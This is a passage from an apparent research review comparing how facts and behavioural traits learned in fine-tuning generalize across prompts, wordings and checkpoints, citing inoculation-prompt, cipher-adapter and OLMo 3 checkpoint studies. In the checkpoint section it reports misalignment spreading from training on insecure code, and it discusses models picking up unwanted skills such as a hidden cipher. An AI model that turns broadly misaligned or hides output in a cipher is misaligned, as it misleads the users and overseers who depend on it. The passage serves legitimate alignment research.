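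The two tests can also give different results on whether a new fact has replaced an old one. After training on changed answers, the models produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but still accepted both as correct. Similarly, Llama used the false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it when asked to criticise it.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, commercial models from OpenAI and Google, showed a weaker form of this with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. A general tendency to answer yes would affect both kinds of wrong song equally, so it can't explain the difference.

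Answering a recognition question takes only one bit, as with a yes-or-no trait, but the question already contains the answer that the model would otherwise have to recall. Comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers is a better way to put facts and traits on equal terms, because it can detect small changes without giving the model the answer.

### Scoring a trait like a fact

Researchers can score some traits in this way too. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish and in capital letters. They wrote ten questions with one correct answer in each language, such as the common word for H₂O, and measured the probabilities of "Agua" and "WATER." When the training prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, only the English answers in capitals became more probable without that prompt. When it was an instruction to use capitals, only the Spanish answers in ordinary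 letters became more probable without it. So the inoculation prompt kept a trait tied to its cue even when the researchers scored the trait by exact answers. The test was small, though, and the training did not have to teach the model the word "Agua."

Judges' scores are harder to compare, because a score of 50 for poetic style may not mean the same as a 50 for reckless advice. Dymkiewicz and colleagues judged each trait by its own standard, except for capital letters, which they counted. To average across six pairs of traits, they rescaled each score using the original model and an ordinary fine-tuned one as reference points. Researchers could do the same for facts, which would make it easier to compare how far fact and trait scores drop outside the training context.

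Fact tests also differ in how many answers they allow. Mehri and Schütze counted a model as correct about Munich's emblem if it ranked the crab above the other animals used for that relation. Each relation had at least five possible answers, so guessing was right at most about 20% of the time. This ranking task is much easier than producing an invented capital from the whole vocabulary, which may make transfer look stronger than in the capitals experiment. But the easier task can't explain why some relations transferred much better than others under the same scoring.

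### The same checkpoints for facts and traits

A comparison between facts and traits can also depend on which checkpoint (saved copy) of a model is tested. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found that checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, varied both in how well they inferred hidden functions and cities and in how much misalignment spread from insecure code. The paper scored inference by whether a model could state the hidden function or city, and misalignment by how much probability the model gave to misaligned answers on a fixed list.

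A researcher who used only one checkpoint could therefore find that inferred facts generalize better than traits, or the reverse, depending on when the developers saved it. The paper doesn't report whether the two kinds of generalization rose and fell together. Its tests without fine-tuning suggest they may not have, since even two tasks based on film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints.

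One test without fine-tuning shows how sudden the changes can be. The prompt contained solved sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In this and most of the other prompting tests, the swings remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. The researchers don't report the same check for the fine-tuning tests, which also concern inferred facts rather than stated ones such as Barrington's film.

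### Other differences between the experiments

Fact and trait experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Stated facts | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | Usually a new link, often to an invented name | Usually a behaviour it could already produce |
| Training examples | Often many wordings with the same answer | Often hundreds or thousands of different requests and replies |
| What the test changes | Wording, direction or the need to combine facts | System prompt or subject |
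| Models | From tens of millions of parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion | From about 4 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, whose size is not public |

Model size alone can't explain the contrast. The reversal curse appeared in the largest GPT-3, while talk of goblins spread to other prompts in Qwen3-4B. The number of examples doesn't separate the two groups neatly either. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each false claim, whereas 208 exchanges about birds changed GPT-4.1's general behaviour. Variety and familiarity are harder to rule out as explanations because they often occur together in trait datasets.

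The tests are hard to compare because they change different things. Jang and colleagues reworded requests for capitals but did not test whether the capitals stayed tied to a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues changed the system prompt but taught no new facts. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far the effects of training spread to subjects absent from the training data. This test has no close equivalent for capitals, since a question about another subject would normally have a different answer.

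*From Style to Facts*, by Zhao and colleagues, calls the division between teaching a model a task or style and teaching it facts "a distinction without a difference". It attributes differences in how well fine-tuning works to concrete features of the training. This fits the success of training on varied documents about false claims. But the study measured how well fine-tuning worked, so it doesn't show that a fact and a trait would spread equally far if those features were matched.

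### A fact and a trait under one cue

The most direct way to compare a fact and a trait is to train a model on both under the same cue, then measure both without it. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained pairs of traits together, such as giving historical context and recommending dangerous sports, but no pair included a new fact.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, came closer by pairing a familiar style with a new skill. They trained a model on French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher that it could not produce on request. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. An inoculation prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher, probably because a prompt can't make a skill less surprising to a model that doesn't yet have it.

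The researchers then attached a separate LoRA add-on that had already learned the cipher, trained the model, and removed the add-on. The model answered in French without reliably using the cipher, although it had never seen an ordinary French word during this training. This shows that one set of examples can teach a familiar behaviour separately from a new skill. It doesn't show which of the two would naturally spread further, because the add-on was there to stop the model from learning the cipher. The experiment also doesn't test how models learn facts, since a cipher is a procedure.

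The LessWrong forum post *do capabilities generalize across propensities* describes a design for testing whether abilities learned under one persona transfer to others. The tasks are chess puzzles, a table lookup and questions about new facts, in this case events after the model's knowledge cutoff. They were chosen because the model would have little or no ability at them beforehand, since existing knowledge might transfer more easily.

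A matched experiment could combine this design with the goblin training. A model would learn who directed *A Journey Through Time* and learn to mention goblins, both under the same system prompt. The researchers would change the system prompt and the wording of the requests separately, and measure how much each change lowered the odds of the director's name and of a goblin being mentioned. They would also need a version with a familiar director and another with an invented creature in place of the goblin, to separate the effect of familiarity from the difference between a fact and a trait.
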